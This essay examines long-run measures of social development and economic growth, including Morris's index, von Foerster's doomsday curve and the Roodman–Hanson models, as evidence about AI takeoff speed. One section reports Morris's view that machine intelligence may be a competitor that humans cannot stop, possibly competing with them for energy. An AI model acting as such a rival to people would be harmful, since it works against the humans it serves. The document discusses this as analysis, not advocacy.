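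Recent work has tried to define information processing more carefully. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* tracks size and "computation" separately instead of using PC1 and PC2. Size is based on three variables and computation on 44, which cover government, infrastructure, information and money. The researchers do not fill in missing values. Separating the two quantities makes it easier to see which is changing, but "computation" becomes a very broad term when the same total includes roads and law courts as well as written records.

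Wolpert and Harper (2024), in *The computational power of a human society*, propose that a society is literally a computer. It takes inputs from its environment and uses stored instructions, such as when to plant wheat or how to make fertilizer, to obtain energy and reproduce itself. They compare Seshat's complexity measures to grading a digital computer as strong, moderate or weak without identifying what it is computing. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) similarly treats societies as distributed systems that combine scattered knowledge to solve collective problems, and suggests that how efficiently they do this limits their growth.

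Computer scientists define the algorithmic complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that can reproduce it. Nobody could write such a program for a society, so Wolpert and Harper suggest counting occupations instead, because each one embodies a set of instructions. In modern American cities, the number of occupations rises with the logarithm of population. At that rate, a city the size of ancient Rome, with about a million people, would have around 400. Fewer than half that many appear in inscriptions and texts from the Roman Empire. American cities of a given size also had fewer occupations in the 1940s than they do now, and fewer still in the 1850s.

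Unlike Seshat's scale for writing, a count of occupations has no fixed maximum, so it could register changes since the industrial revolution. But Wolpert and Harper point out that a nuclear physicist probably carries out more complex procedures than a beet farmer, and that the same occupations can be organized in more or less productive ways. The Roman figure also depends on which jobs people mentioned in writing, so the count would tend to rise with literacy even if the work stayed the same. Wolpert and Harper describe their paper as a research agenda, and the long-run dataset of occupations it calls for was still only planned when they wrote it.

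## Morris's measures of energy capture and information technology

Seshat's information score reaches its maximum with the Roman Empire, and the database's main series stop by about 1900. The social development index that Morris published in 2010 runs to 2000 CE and has no fixed maximum, so it covers both the steam engine and the computer. Morris has also projected the index to 2100 and discussed what the projection might mean for AI.

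### Four traits and 1,000 points

Morris defines social development as a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done. He measures it with four traits: energy capture, organization, war-making capacity and information technology. He measures organization by the population of the largest city. On each trait, the region that did better in 2000 CE, of the two he compares, gets 250 points, and the other scores are meant to be in proportion. Americans captured about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2000, so one energy point is worth 920 kilocalories.

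The highest possible total for 2000 is 1,000. The West gets 906 and the East gets 565. The West falls short of the maximum because Tokyo was larger than any Western city. Morris gave the traits equal weight because he saw no good reason to favour one of them. He took the equal weighting from an index that the anthropologist Raoul Naroll published in 1956.

### Energy from foragers to modern Americans

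Energy capture includes food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials. An adult needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, but it takes about ten calories of feed to produce one of meat, so a modern diet rich in meat represents about 10,000. These are some of Morris's estimates for the leading region of each half of Eurasia and its offshoots, in kilocalories per person per day:

| Date | West | East |
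|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 5000 BCE | 8,000 | 6,500 |
| 3000 BCE | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| 1000 BCE | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| 100 CE | 31,000 | 27,000 |
| 700 CE | 25,000 | 27,000 |
| 1200 CE | 26,500 | 30,500 |
| 1700 CE | 32,000 | 33,000 |
| 1800 CE | 38,000 | 36,000 |
| 1900 CE | 92,000 | 49,000 |
| 2000 CE | 230,000 | 104,000 |

The values for 2000 come from United Nations statistics. For 1900, Morris combined data on fuel and population, and attributed about 41,000 of the West's 92,000 kilocalories to fossil fuels, 8,000 to food and feed, and 43,000 to wood and other biomass. In 1800, fossil fuels supplied 7,000 of 38,000. The biomass figures are the weakest, since the peasants who depended on biomass left few records. These figures also affect how abrupt industrialization looks. Industrial output per person grew faster than energy capture in the nineteenth century, partly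 because coal replaced wood and muscle power that had been missing from output statistics.

Morris considers his figure for 14,000 BCE more secure than any other before the eighteenth century. Foragers could not have survived for long on much less than 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, and the remains of their huts and tools suggest that they used roughly another 2,000 for everything else.

The Roman figure is more controversial. Economic historians usually estimate how much food Romans needed and add a percentage for other consumption. The largest addition anyone had proposed was 75 percent, and the highest resulting estimate for Italy was about 12,700 kilocalories per working day. Wages from Rome and Pompeii would have bought an average of about 25,000 kilocalories of wheat a day, but individual figures range from 12,000 to more than 43,000. The energy historian Vaclav Smil put American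 energy use at 30 to 50 times Roman levels, which implies only 4,600 to 7,700 kilocalories for Rome.

Morris argues that these methods miss most of the fuel and materials that Romans used. He points to their large houses, mass-produced pottery, shipwrecks and lead pollution, and to a single dump in Rome that holds the remains of 25 million oil jars. He suspects that the addition for non-food energy should be about 400 percent. The archaeology is strong evidence against the lowest estimates, but Morris doesn't derive the 400 percent figure from it.

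The shape of the series depends on the Roman estimate. If Morris is right, the West took sixteen centuries to get back to its level of 100 CE. If Smil is right about Rome and Morris about 1700, energy capture grew at least fourfold in that time and there was no long plateau before industrialization. Morris tested a milder change, halving the growth he had estimated for the first millennium BCE and doubling the growth between 700 and 1500 CE. This made the curve smoother, but the sharp rise after 1800 remained.

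For the 13,500 years between the Ice Age foragers and classical Greece, Morris had no firm figures. He compared houses, tools and temples from different dates, then chose values that gave plausible growth rates. A widely reprinted 1971 diagram by the geoscientist Earl Cook, which gave no sources, had suggested 12,000 kilocalories for farmers around 5000 BCE. Morris lowered this to 8,000, partly because Cook's figure would mean growth slowed afterwards, whereas the archaeological evidence suggests it accelerated. He also rejected much higher or lower values for 1300 BCE because they implied "strangely slow or strangely fast rates of change" in the following centuries.

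This is a reasonable way to fill gaps, but it means the series can't be used as evidence that early growth was smooth. The wide spacing of the estimates also hides disruption. States collapsed from Mesopotamia to Egypt between 2200 and 2000 BCE, yet the Western figure rises from 16,000 in 2250 BCE to 17,000 in 2000 BCE, by which time Egypt had recovered. Morris acknowledges this problem, citing lake villages in central Europe that archaeologists have dated precisely from tree rings, where an apparently smooth trend turned out to be a series of short booms and collapses.

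Measuring energy rather than income also matters. The economic historian Gregory Clark argued that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person 100,000 years earlier, and drew income as a roughly flat line that rises sharply with industrialization. Morris replies that population growth used up gains in food but not gains in housing, clothing and other goods. His series therefore rises more than ninefold before 1800.

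Even so, growth rates calculated from Morris's figures jump in the nineteenth century. Western energy capture per person grew by about 0.1 percent a year in the seventeenth century, 0.17 percent in the eighteenth, and 0.9 percent in both the nineteenth and the twentieth. This looks more like a step change than steady acceleration, though with only one value per century, we can't tell when the rate changed. Some of the twentieth-century growth may also come from a change in the region measured, since the Western core included Germany, France, Britain and the United States in 1900 but only the United States by 2000.

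### Literacy multiplied by media

The information technology score combines how many people could handle written information with how good their media were. Morris sorts adult men into those with full, medium and basic skills. Full skills mean being able to read and write connected prose or use more advanced mathematics, while basic skills may mean no more than writing a name. The formula is:

Score = m × (0.5F + 0.25M + 0.15B) × (1 + w)

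F, M and B are the percentages of men at each level, w is women's score as a fraction of men's, and m is a multiplier for the speed and reach of the available media. For the West in 2000, Morris puts all men at the full level and women equal to them, which gives 100 literacy points. The multiplier is 2.5, so the score is 250. Dividing an earlier score by its multiplier gives its literacy points.

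| Western core | Literacy points | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | About 29 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 1900 | About 64 | 0.05 | 3.19 |
| 2000 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |

The score rises 78-fold in the twentieth century. Literacy points rise by only 57 percent, so almost all of the increase comes from the multiplier, which rises 50-fold. Morris knew of no earlier attempt to measure this improvement. After reading histories of radio, the telephone and computing, he chose a factor of 50 as his "sense" of it, and a factor of five for the nineteenth century.

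If the multiplier for 1900 were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the 1900 score would be 31.9. The twentieth-century rise would then be eightfold, and the nineteenth-century rise would grow from 11-fold to 110-fold. The choice of multiplier therefore affects which century appears to have the larger rise, but not the total increase since 1800, which is about 860-fold.

A purely technical measure would give very different scores. In the version of Moore's law that Morris uses, the cost-effectiveness of storing and retrieving information has doubled every 18 months since 1950. If he had scored the West by that rule, its 2000 score would be over a billion times its 1950 score, and the information technology of 1970 would have been too primitive to register. Morris calls this ridiculous, since people in 1970 had telephones and books, and new media had not replaced speech or writing. He is right that a billionfold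 gain in computing doesn't let a society do a billion times more with information, but nobody has established the right conversion.

Growth in the Eastern score depends heavily on Morris's categories. He classed Japan in 1900 as still largely pre-electrical, which reduced its 30 literacy points to a score of 0.30. The score then rises 630-fold by 2000, but it would have risen 126-fold if he had used the Western multiplier for 1900.

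Before 1800 the scores are too small to show much. Purely oral cultures score zero, and the West gets 0.02 points for most of the period between 2000 and 600 BCE and 0.04 under the early Roman Empire. The smallest possible change is 0.01. Printing has no multiplier of its own, because Morris thinks it mainly produced more and cheaper texts, which the literacy figures already capture. He tried doubling the multiplier for the centuries of printing, and the graph hardly changed. The proposed thresholds in the Seshat data would require better record-keeping to have come before the growth of ancient states, and Morris's series is too coarse to show whether it did.

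### What the total measures

The traits nominally have equal weights, but Currie (2014) points out in *Developing Scales of Development* that energy generally supplies 75 percent or more of the total. The imbalance comes from scaling every trait against its value in 2000. A forager already captured nearly 2 percent as much energy as a modern American, while ancient cities, armies and scribes amounted to far smaller fractions of their modern counterparts. Energy makes up 97 percent of the Western total in 3000 BCE, 78 percent in 1 CE and 88 percent in 1500.

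Until 1800 the index measures almost only energy capture. Energy's share then falls to 59 percent in 1900 and 28 percent in 2000, so the index measures different things at different dates. War-making and information technology account for two-thirds of the 736 points the West gained in the twentieth century. Both scores depend heavily on Morris's judgment of how much better modern technology is. He puts the twentieth-century gain in war-making at fifty-fold, the same factor he uses for electronic media.

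Currie also argues that a single scale cannot reveal whether societies developed along different paths. Currie works on Seshat, which takes the opposite approach and codes many overlapping variables. In 1800, for example, the West had 50.6 points and the East 49.8, but the West's war-making score was four times the East's and its information score more than twice as high, while the East's largest city was bigger. By 1900 the West had 170 points and the East 71. The 1800 totals gave no indication of this gap because war-making and information technology, where the West had a large lead, together added less than one point to its total.

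Morris acknowledges the imbalance and, according to Currie, shows that the overall pattern is much the same if he takes the logarithm of each score before adding them, so that a doubling counts equally on every trait. This reduces the influence of energy but increases that of the traits that grew fastest. War-making and information technology would then account for about four-fifths of the West's twentieth-century gain. A study of abrupt change would therefore depend mostly on these two measures, which rest on judgment, rather than on energy, which has fairly good modern statistics.

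Morris also tried an index of energy alone, since organization, weapons and media are all ways of using energy. The West still led for most of the period, and growth still took off after 1800. He kept the other traits because energy capture has only a little more than doubled since 1900, which in his view understates how much the world changed. As a further check, Currie compares the largest cities, which he considers the most objective of the four measures, and finds much the same changes in the lead between East and West.

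### Errors of 10 and 20 percent

Morris assumes that all his scores are somewhat wrong and asks how wrong they would have to be to overturn his account. He first raises all the Western scores by 10 percent and lowers all the Eastern ones by 10 percent, then does the reverse. With the Western scores lowered and the Eastern ones raised, the West leads for 56 percent of the time since the Ice Age instead of 92.5 percent, but the main pattern survives. It does not survive errors of 20 percent, which put either the West ahead the whole time or the East ahead for about 90 percent of it, depending on which scores are raised.

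Morris dismisses these last results because they have absurd implications, such as the Roman Empire scoring only five points below industrial Japan. He concludes that his errors are probably below 10 percent and certainly below 20. That conclusion depends on historians' general sense of which societies were more developed, which also guided many of the estimates.

The tests were designed to show which region led, and they don't measure how abruptly scores changed. Raising every Western score by 10 percent leaves the growth rates and doubling times unchanged. A more useful test would apply different errors to different dates. If the Western score for 1800 should be 20 percent higher and the score for 1900 20 percent lower, the nineteenth-century rise falls from 3.4-fold to 2.2-fold. This is still much larger than the 24 percent rise in the eighteenth century, so errors of this size would not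 remove the industrial break. They could easily remove smaller changes, such as the West's 7 percent rise between 1500 and 1600.

### The same scores on different graphs

On a linear scale, the index is almost flat until about 1800 and then rises almost vertically. The axis has to reach 906, so all Western scores before 1800 fit into the bottom 6 percent. A logarithmic scale shows that scores had been rising for most of the past 16,000 years. Morris prefers the logarithmic graph and describes growth since 1800 as an extreme example of a much older process rather than a complete break.

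The logarithmic graph makes early growth visible, but the modern rise still appears as a very sharp bend. The Western score rose nearly 12-fold in the 15,800 years before 1800 and 18-fold in the next 200 years. Its average growth rate was about 0.016 percent a year before 1800 and 1.4 percent afterwards, equivalent to doubling every 4,500 years and every 48 years.

A graph's end date also affects which changes stand out. In slides published by the Hoover Institution, Morris plots peak energy capture per person first up to 2000 CE and then only up to 1500. The top of the vertical axis drops from 250,000 kilocalories to 35,000, and the rise of ancient Rome, invisible on the first graph, becomes the most prominent feature of the second.

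In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser plots Morris's energy and war-making scores from 1000 BCE onward on ordinary axes, alongside life expectancy, income, poverty and democracy. He concludes that no other transition in recorded history affected human well-being nearly as much as the industrial revolution, and suggests that AI able to automate most human labour would have far more impact than a universal cure for cancer. He compares the size of changes more than their speed. He notes that very large differences in well-being took many decades to build, and that a curve for the whole world would probably be less steep than Morris's, which covers only the leading regions.

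### From 900 points to 5,000

In 2010, Morris wrote that there was good reason to expect both East and West to reach at least 5,000 points by 2100. In a later interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he said this would happen if current rates of increase continued. It would mean four times as much change in a century as in the whole period since the Ice Age.

That comparison is in points, so it depends on using a linear scale. Proportionally, the rise from 906 to 5,000 is 5.5-fold, while the rise since the Ice Age was about 208-fold. The West's score rose 5.3-fold in the twentieth century, so the projection extends growth at nearly the same percentage rate, without the new acceleration that an intelligence explosion would bring.

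The projection also depends heavily on the method. If each Western trait repeated its own twentieth-century growth, energy would reach about 620 points in 2100 and cities about 400, but war-making would reach 12,500 and information technology 19,600, for a total of about 33,000. If the 1900 media multiplier were ten times higher, the same calculation would give about 15,500. These totals come from the same historical record, and they differ because of how an analyst combines the traits and rates 1900 media such as the telegraph.

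Morris also projected that the East would catch up with the West in 2103, though he told 80,000 Hours to take this "for what it's worth". Using his published scores for 1900 and 2000, if each region kept growing at the same percentage rate, the East would catch up in about 2118. If each region instead gained as many points per century as it did in the twentieth, the East would never catch up, because the West gained more.

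### What Morris says about AI

The index provides little direct information about AI. Its literacy component was already at its maximum in the West by 2000, so any further rise in the information score has to come from the multiplier. Anyone extending the index to AI would have to decide how many points to give a machine that reads and writes on its own.

Morris bases his views about AI mostly on evolution. He told 80,000 Hours that machine intelligence is better understood as a new competitor than as a new technology, and that people may be no more able to stop it than Neanderthals were to stop modern humans. He doubts that machines would want to merge with people, and thinks the two might compete for energy, although a superintelligence could perhaps find energy sources that made human consumption trivial. He also discussed a colleague's comparison with horses, whose numbers grew greatly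 after people domesticated them and fell by more than 90 percent once engines replaced them.

These analogies suggest what could happen, but not how likely it is or how fast it would happen. Morris himself asks whether reasoning from past extinctions is the right approach to something unprecedented.

Morris's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that growth might be due for another step change. At 3.5 percent a year, the world economy would be about 30 times larger after a century, and at 10.5 percent about 22,000 times larger. Morris agreed that the historical record supports the premise, and said that current assumptions could be overturned as abruptly as earlier ones were in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In his own research, however, he describes a gradual agricultural revolution, in which people in south-west Asia took about 2,000 years to replace most wild food with domesticated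 plants and animals, and energy capture took some 6,000 years to double.

Morris warns several times against extrapolation, and says everything suggests that the future will not simply continue the recent past. He tells the story of a turkey that has eaten well every morning for 300 days and concludes that it is safe, just before Thanksgiving. For Morris, the lesson is that people should study the forces behind long-run trends, including the ones that could end them. The story also applies to projections of his index, since the turkey's mistake was to trust a long and consistent trend.

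Morris thinks that either catastrophe or a transformation of humanity is much more likely than a future like the present with better technology. He considers nuclear war the greatest threat to humanity and observes that major shifts in wealth and power have always brought massive violence. His index also contains long declines. The Western score fell by a third between 100 and 700 CE and did not pass its Roman peak until the eighteenth century.

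A score of 5,000 is therefore a projection, the result of assuming that past growth continues. A forecast would also include the probability that it does. Morris came close to a forecast in 2010, when he said there was good reason to expect such a score, but he gave no probability for it or for collapse. Even an exactly correct projection would not show how fast takeoff was, because a region could reach the same score in 2100 by growing steadily for a hundred years or by growing only in the 2090s.

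## Whether world output accelerated steadily or in jumps

Morris's projection to 2100 assumes a roughly constant percentage growth rate, but over the long run that rate has risen enormously. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. Michael Kremer and David Roodman describe a growth rate that climbs as the economy gets larger, with the industrial revolution as part of one long, smooth curve. The economist Robin Hanson instead describes a few eras, each with its own steady growth rate, separated by shifts to a new rate. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the ancient figures behind the smooth curve and found them too weak to support it. Christiano and Roodman replied in the comments.

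The choice between the two models matters for takeoff speed because the smooth curve implies that doubling times shorten gradually, while the jump model allows a new era to arrive within a few years.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Kremer's 1993 model assumes that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Until recent times, better techniques mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. A larger population therefore improved its techniques faster, which made it grow faster still.

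In a simple version, output is A × P^(2/3), where P is population and A is the level of technology. The exponent is below 1 because extra workers share the same land. If output per person stays at subsistence, P rises in proportion to A³, so population grows at three times the percentage rate of technology. If every person also adds equally to the growth rate of technology, that rate is gP for some constant g. Population's percentage growth rate is then 3gP, which is proportional to population.

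If existing knowledge doesn't help people to find more of it, each person adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Population growth is then proportional to P^(2/3), which is a weaker effect but still an accelerating one. Both versions are cases of one equation:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The percentage growth rate is s·y^B, where y is population or output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last.

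In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman puts B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling takes 0.68 times as long as the last. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next ones would take about 13, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1.3 and 0.9 years. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because the world would complete a four-year doubling more than five years before its first one-year doubling began. Any smooth hyperbola with B below 2 also gives a slow takeoff, since a four-year doubling leads straight into a one-year doubling only at B = 2.

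### The doomsday of November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind, with B close to 1, to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population on that day was a little over 8 billion, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, and the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. The forecast was wrong even allowing for that margin. By the formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The actual growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

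The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. The curve therefore matched two thousand years of data and some three decades of later data before it failed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen faults the model for ignoring that people might choose to have fewer children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, thinks this criticism treats a tongue-in-cheek paper as a forecast, and that von Foerster expected social or biological limits to intervene. On either reading, the link between a more productive world and a faster-growing population stopped holding, and nothing in the earlier data had shown that it would.

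### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Roodman modelled output instead of population because he considers it a better sign of a society's capacity to innovate. He also added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, that change the size of the economy and therefore how fast it grows afterwards, so small early shocks can have very large later effects. In one of 20 simulated histories that start from the world of 10,000 BCE, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE. The median date of explosion is 1527.

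When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. The range allows for random shocks and for uncertainty about the model's four parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Christiano distrusts these dates because the model treats shocks as independent, whereas one stagnant period makes another more likely.

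Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date, simulating many paths forward and checking where actual output fell among them. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier rapid growth. For any three given dates, the chance of that result by luck alone is about one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Davidson's ratios for 1100 to 1913 support this conclusion, because they are between 2 and 3, while a smooth curve with B = 0.55 would give about 1.5.

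The four data points since 1990 are low because growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Output took 19 years to double from 2000, whereas the fitted curve would have doubled it in about 15. If the series of shortening doublings started from the actual 19-year doubling, output would reach infinity around 2060. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says it is unclear whether forecasters should look to the very long acceleration or to the recent stagnation.

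Roodman has a theoretical reason to take the curve seriously. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects, and this keeps growth steady. Roodman lets people invest in technology as they do in factories. His example is an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four within a generation, output quadruples, because twice the inputs work with twice the technology. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each. All four triple, from two to six, and output rises ninefold to 36.

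This shows that acceleration follows from ordinary assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee any particular future. Delays in adopting inventions are enough to keep modeled output from reaching infinity, although it could still become enormous. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, modeled output took off and then crashed. He treats the explosion as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and names AI as the most plausible route to another surge.

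### Hanson's three eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits separate exponential curves to world output since two million BCE. The table gives the results of Hanson's preferred model from the May 2000 version.

| Era | Doubling time | Becomes the larger part of the economy | Speed relative to the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | |
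| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 144 times |

The last date looks odd because the model allows a shift between eras to be gradual. It combines an old sector x and a new sector y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is a plain sum when a = 1. A higher a makes the shift sharper, and a value near zero makes it very slow. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for the shift from foraging to farming, which Hanson explains by the two competing for land and labour, but only 0.094 for the shift from farming to industry.

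At that value, the world's growth rate takes more than four centuries to cover the middle 80% of the rise from the farming rate to the industrial one. Hanson's industrial "jump" is therefore a long, smooth acceleration, and over the past few centuries his model and Roodman's differ less than their descriptions suggest. Both models also overpredict recent growth. Hanson's curve would have doubled output in about 13 years from 2000, and it implies that growth should now be accelerating towards a doubling every six years.

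Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best simple hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable parameters for 54 data points, so we should expect it to fit better than a curve with two or three.

To estimate how fast a possible next era would grow, Hanson assumed that it would outpace the industrial era by a factor seen in an earlier transition. He had three such factors because he also counted the shift from the growth of animal brains, which doubled every 34 million years over the past 550 million years, to the growth of forager populations. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. The closeness of these estimates is weak evidence that they are precise, because they come from only three cases, one of which uses a measure other than economic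 output.

The date when the industrial era will end is much less certain. If it had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Counting doublings of the industrial sector alone gives 2067 or 2075, and comparisons with brain growth give 2072 or 2120. When Hanson refitted the preferred model to data up to 1900, it predicted 22-fold growth over the next century, but output actually grew 37-fold. The prediction was too low mainly because the model dated the arrival of the industrial era 40 years too late.

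Hanson also sketched a case in which the change began around 2041. The growth rate that year would be only 6 percent above its old level, but within six years the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. On his parameters, output would not quite double in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson restated the forecast as a shift, within a century or so, to an economy that doubles every month or faster, with the shift itself taking less than five years. He acknowledged there that the data on the foraging and early farming eras are poor.

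### Where the ancient figures come from

The three models depend on much the same early numbers, so they are not fully separate readings of history. Kremer took his population figures from 10,000 BCE onwards mainly from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). For earlier dates he used Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates. The economist Brad De Long then used this population series to estimate world output, and Hanson used De Long's estimates. Roodman's first figure also relies on McEvedy and Jones's estimate of 4 million people.

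De Long had no independent evidence of what people produced in antiquity. He calculated income per person from population growth rates, using a simple relation that seems to hold in poor societies. His output estimates for early periods, like Roodman's, therefore can't confirm the population figures.

McEvedy and Jones had some censuses from Rome and China, and wrote of their other estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for the whole period from 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book that was decades old by 1993. Christiano, summarizing the critique, notes that the people who made such estimates often relied on their own ideas of how populations grow. A growth model fitted to their estimates may simply recover those ideas.

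For the foraging era, Hanson replaced Deevey's three figures with two from later research: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Together with the figure of 4 million for 10,000 BCE, these give doubling times of about 220,000 years in the first interval and 250,000 in the second, so the growth rate is nearly constant, as Hanson's model requires. But the population could have surged and crashed many times between these three points. The earliest figure also comes from genetic evidence. One of Garfinkel's commenters warned that geneticists measure "effective" population size, which reflects how much diversity people pass on and can fall while the number of people rises, for instance when one group wipes out another. Garfinkel agreed that such data probably provide little information about total numbers.

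### How much depends on the year 1

Whether growth appears to have sped up between the spread of farming and the early modern period depends on one figure, the estimate of world population in 1 CE. In the series that Kremer used, the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. The table shows how the doubling times change if the true figure for 1 CE was 255 million, or 50% higher.

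| Population in 1 CE | Doubling time before 1 CE | Doubling time from 1 CE to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,040 years |

Growth speeds up with the first figure, as the smooth curve predicts, but slows down with the second. The two periods have equal growth rates if the population in 1 CE was 231 million, only 36 percent above the standard estimate. Christiano accepts that the error could easily be twofold or more, which he says is enough to "totally kill" any inference about growth rates from this comparison.

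Garfinkel also ran a regression on the population series, estimating b in this equation:

(dP/dt)/P = a·P^b

Growth is exponential if b is 0 and follows Kremer's version of hyperbolic growth if b is 1. Using only the data up to 1700 gave a range for b of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. The estimate became clearly greater than zero only when data from about 1750 onwards were included. Giving more weight to longer intervals made b clearly positive for most of the period, but that result came mainly from one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, and disappeared when that interval was left out.

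These results count against B = 1 but not against a weaker acceleration, since a range that reaches 0.5 includes values that would still lead to explosive growth. The early data are consistent with both steady growth and moderate acceleration. Garfinkel draws much the same conclusion, and gives the regressions little weight because the data are so bad.

Garfinkel points out that a regression on the whole series, including modern times, would give a b well above zero even if the population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by exactly 2 percent a year. A positive b for all of history therefore shows only that growth is faster now than it used to be, which nobody disputes. Roodman thinks this is unfair to Kremer, who also checked whether his model's errors followed a pattern. Such checks can reveal a sudden break, because a smooth curve fitted to one would miss in the same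 direction for long stretches. They are less useful when the early values are smooth guesses.

### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists also estimate past growth by counting how many dated remains, such as charcoal and human bones, survive in a region from each period. They correct the counts for the tendency of older remains to disappear. More remains suggest more people. Because the dates come from radioactive decay in the remains, these series do not depend on McEvedy and Jones.

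According to Garfinkel, most archaeological estimates of regional populations show a short, large burst of growth, which the archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many regions the population then levelled off or fell. Averaged over the few thousand years around each burst, growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. Christiano thinks the evidence allows an average doubling time of around 2,000 years before 1 CE. If so, growth from 1 to 1500 CE need not have been any faster than before, which would remove one of the arguments for a long acceleration.

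The method's weaknesses matter most at the transition to farming. When foragers settle down and farm, they build different houses, burn different amounts of fuel and bury their dead differently, so the quantity of remains can jump even if the population does not. Christiano expects that, after studying radiocarbon counts closely, he wouldn't trust them across such a change. The link to farming is also doubtful in places. Many of the regions already had some agriculture, and Garfinkel isn't sure whether archaeologists dated the start of "intensive" farming independently or placed it where the counts began to rise. He worked from published graphs, did no statistical analysis of his own, and gave a one-in-three chance that the counts are close to useless for choosing between the models. Alex Lintz was then working on a more rigorous analysis, which Garfinkel expected to replace this part of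 his argument.

Like an average across Seshat's areas, the world total could also have risen smoothly even if every region jumped.

The two models also differ over the long foraging era before farming, but the counts can't help us choose between them there. Christiano concedes that continuous acceleration would be hard to defend if population growth before farming had been zero rather than slow. He thinks it was probably slow but positive, and that the figures for 100,000 to 10,000 years ago are too noisy to distinguish slow growth from none.

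### The case for a single break

Because the early numbers reveal so little, Garfinkel turns to what historians know about how economies worked. He leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which some barrier fell or some feedback began around the industrial revolution, and the world moved from slow to fast growth over a few centuries. Most prominent economic historians, including Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen, hold some version of this view.

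In Allen's account, expanding trade made English wages unusually high in the early modern period. High wages made labour-saving machines worth building, and cheap coal made them affordable to run. Once industry could pay for systematic research, growth sustained itself and spread abroad. Population size plays little part in this account. China had something like 30 times as many people as Britain, yet historians usually find very little technical progress there in the same period. If more people produced more ideas, as Kremer's model suggests, we would not expect the breakthrough to come in a small country that had recently been an economic backwater.

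The sources of growth also changed. Garfinkel recalls from a history of the Chinese economy that growth between 200 and 1800 CE came largely from new crops, newly cleared land and wider markets, and much less from better machines. Almost all energy came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned, which limited the supply. Fossil fuels removed that limit, but coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, so it cannot explain why growth had already sped up between 1500 and 1800.

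Modern countries show that barriers to growth can matter more than a country's size. For much of its history, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's because of their different institutions. Garfinkel suggests that every country may have faced similar barriers before industrialization. Roodman answers that economists use "technology" to cover institutions and culture as well as machines, and that more people means more societies trying out different arrangements. This broad definition makes Kremer's model harder to refute but less informative, since almost any cause of growth can then count as an idea.

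Christiano saw the difference between Britain and China as noise. On the scale of Roodman's model, random variation shifts events by around 500 years, so a Chinese industrial revolution a few centuries after the British one would fit the smooth curve well. He pointed to China's rapid population growth in the eighteenth century as a sign that China was not far behind. Garfinkel replied that much of that growth came from maize and potatoes, which Europeans had brought from the Americas and which grow on land unsuited to rice or wheat. By one set of estimates, China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that the surge looked like a blip, but still thought China had a good chance of innovating rapidly again within 500 years.

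That exchange weakens the argument from Britain's small size, but it doesn't prove that output followed a smooth curve. If an error of 500 years is consistent with the model, very few events could count as evidence against it.

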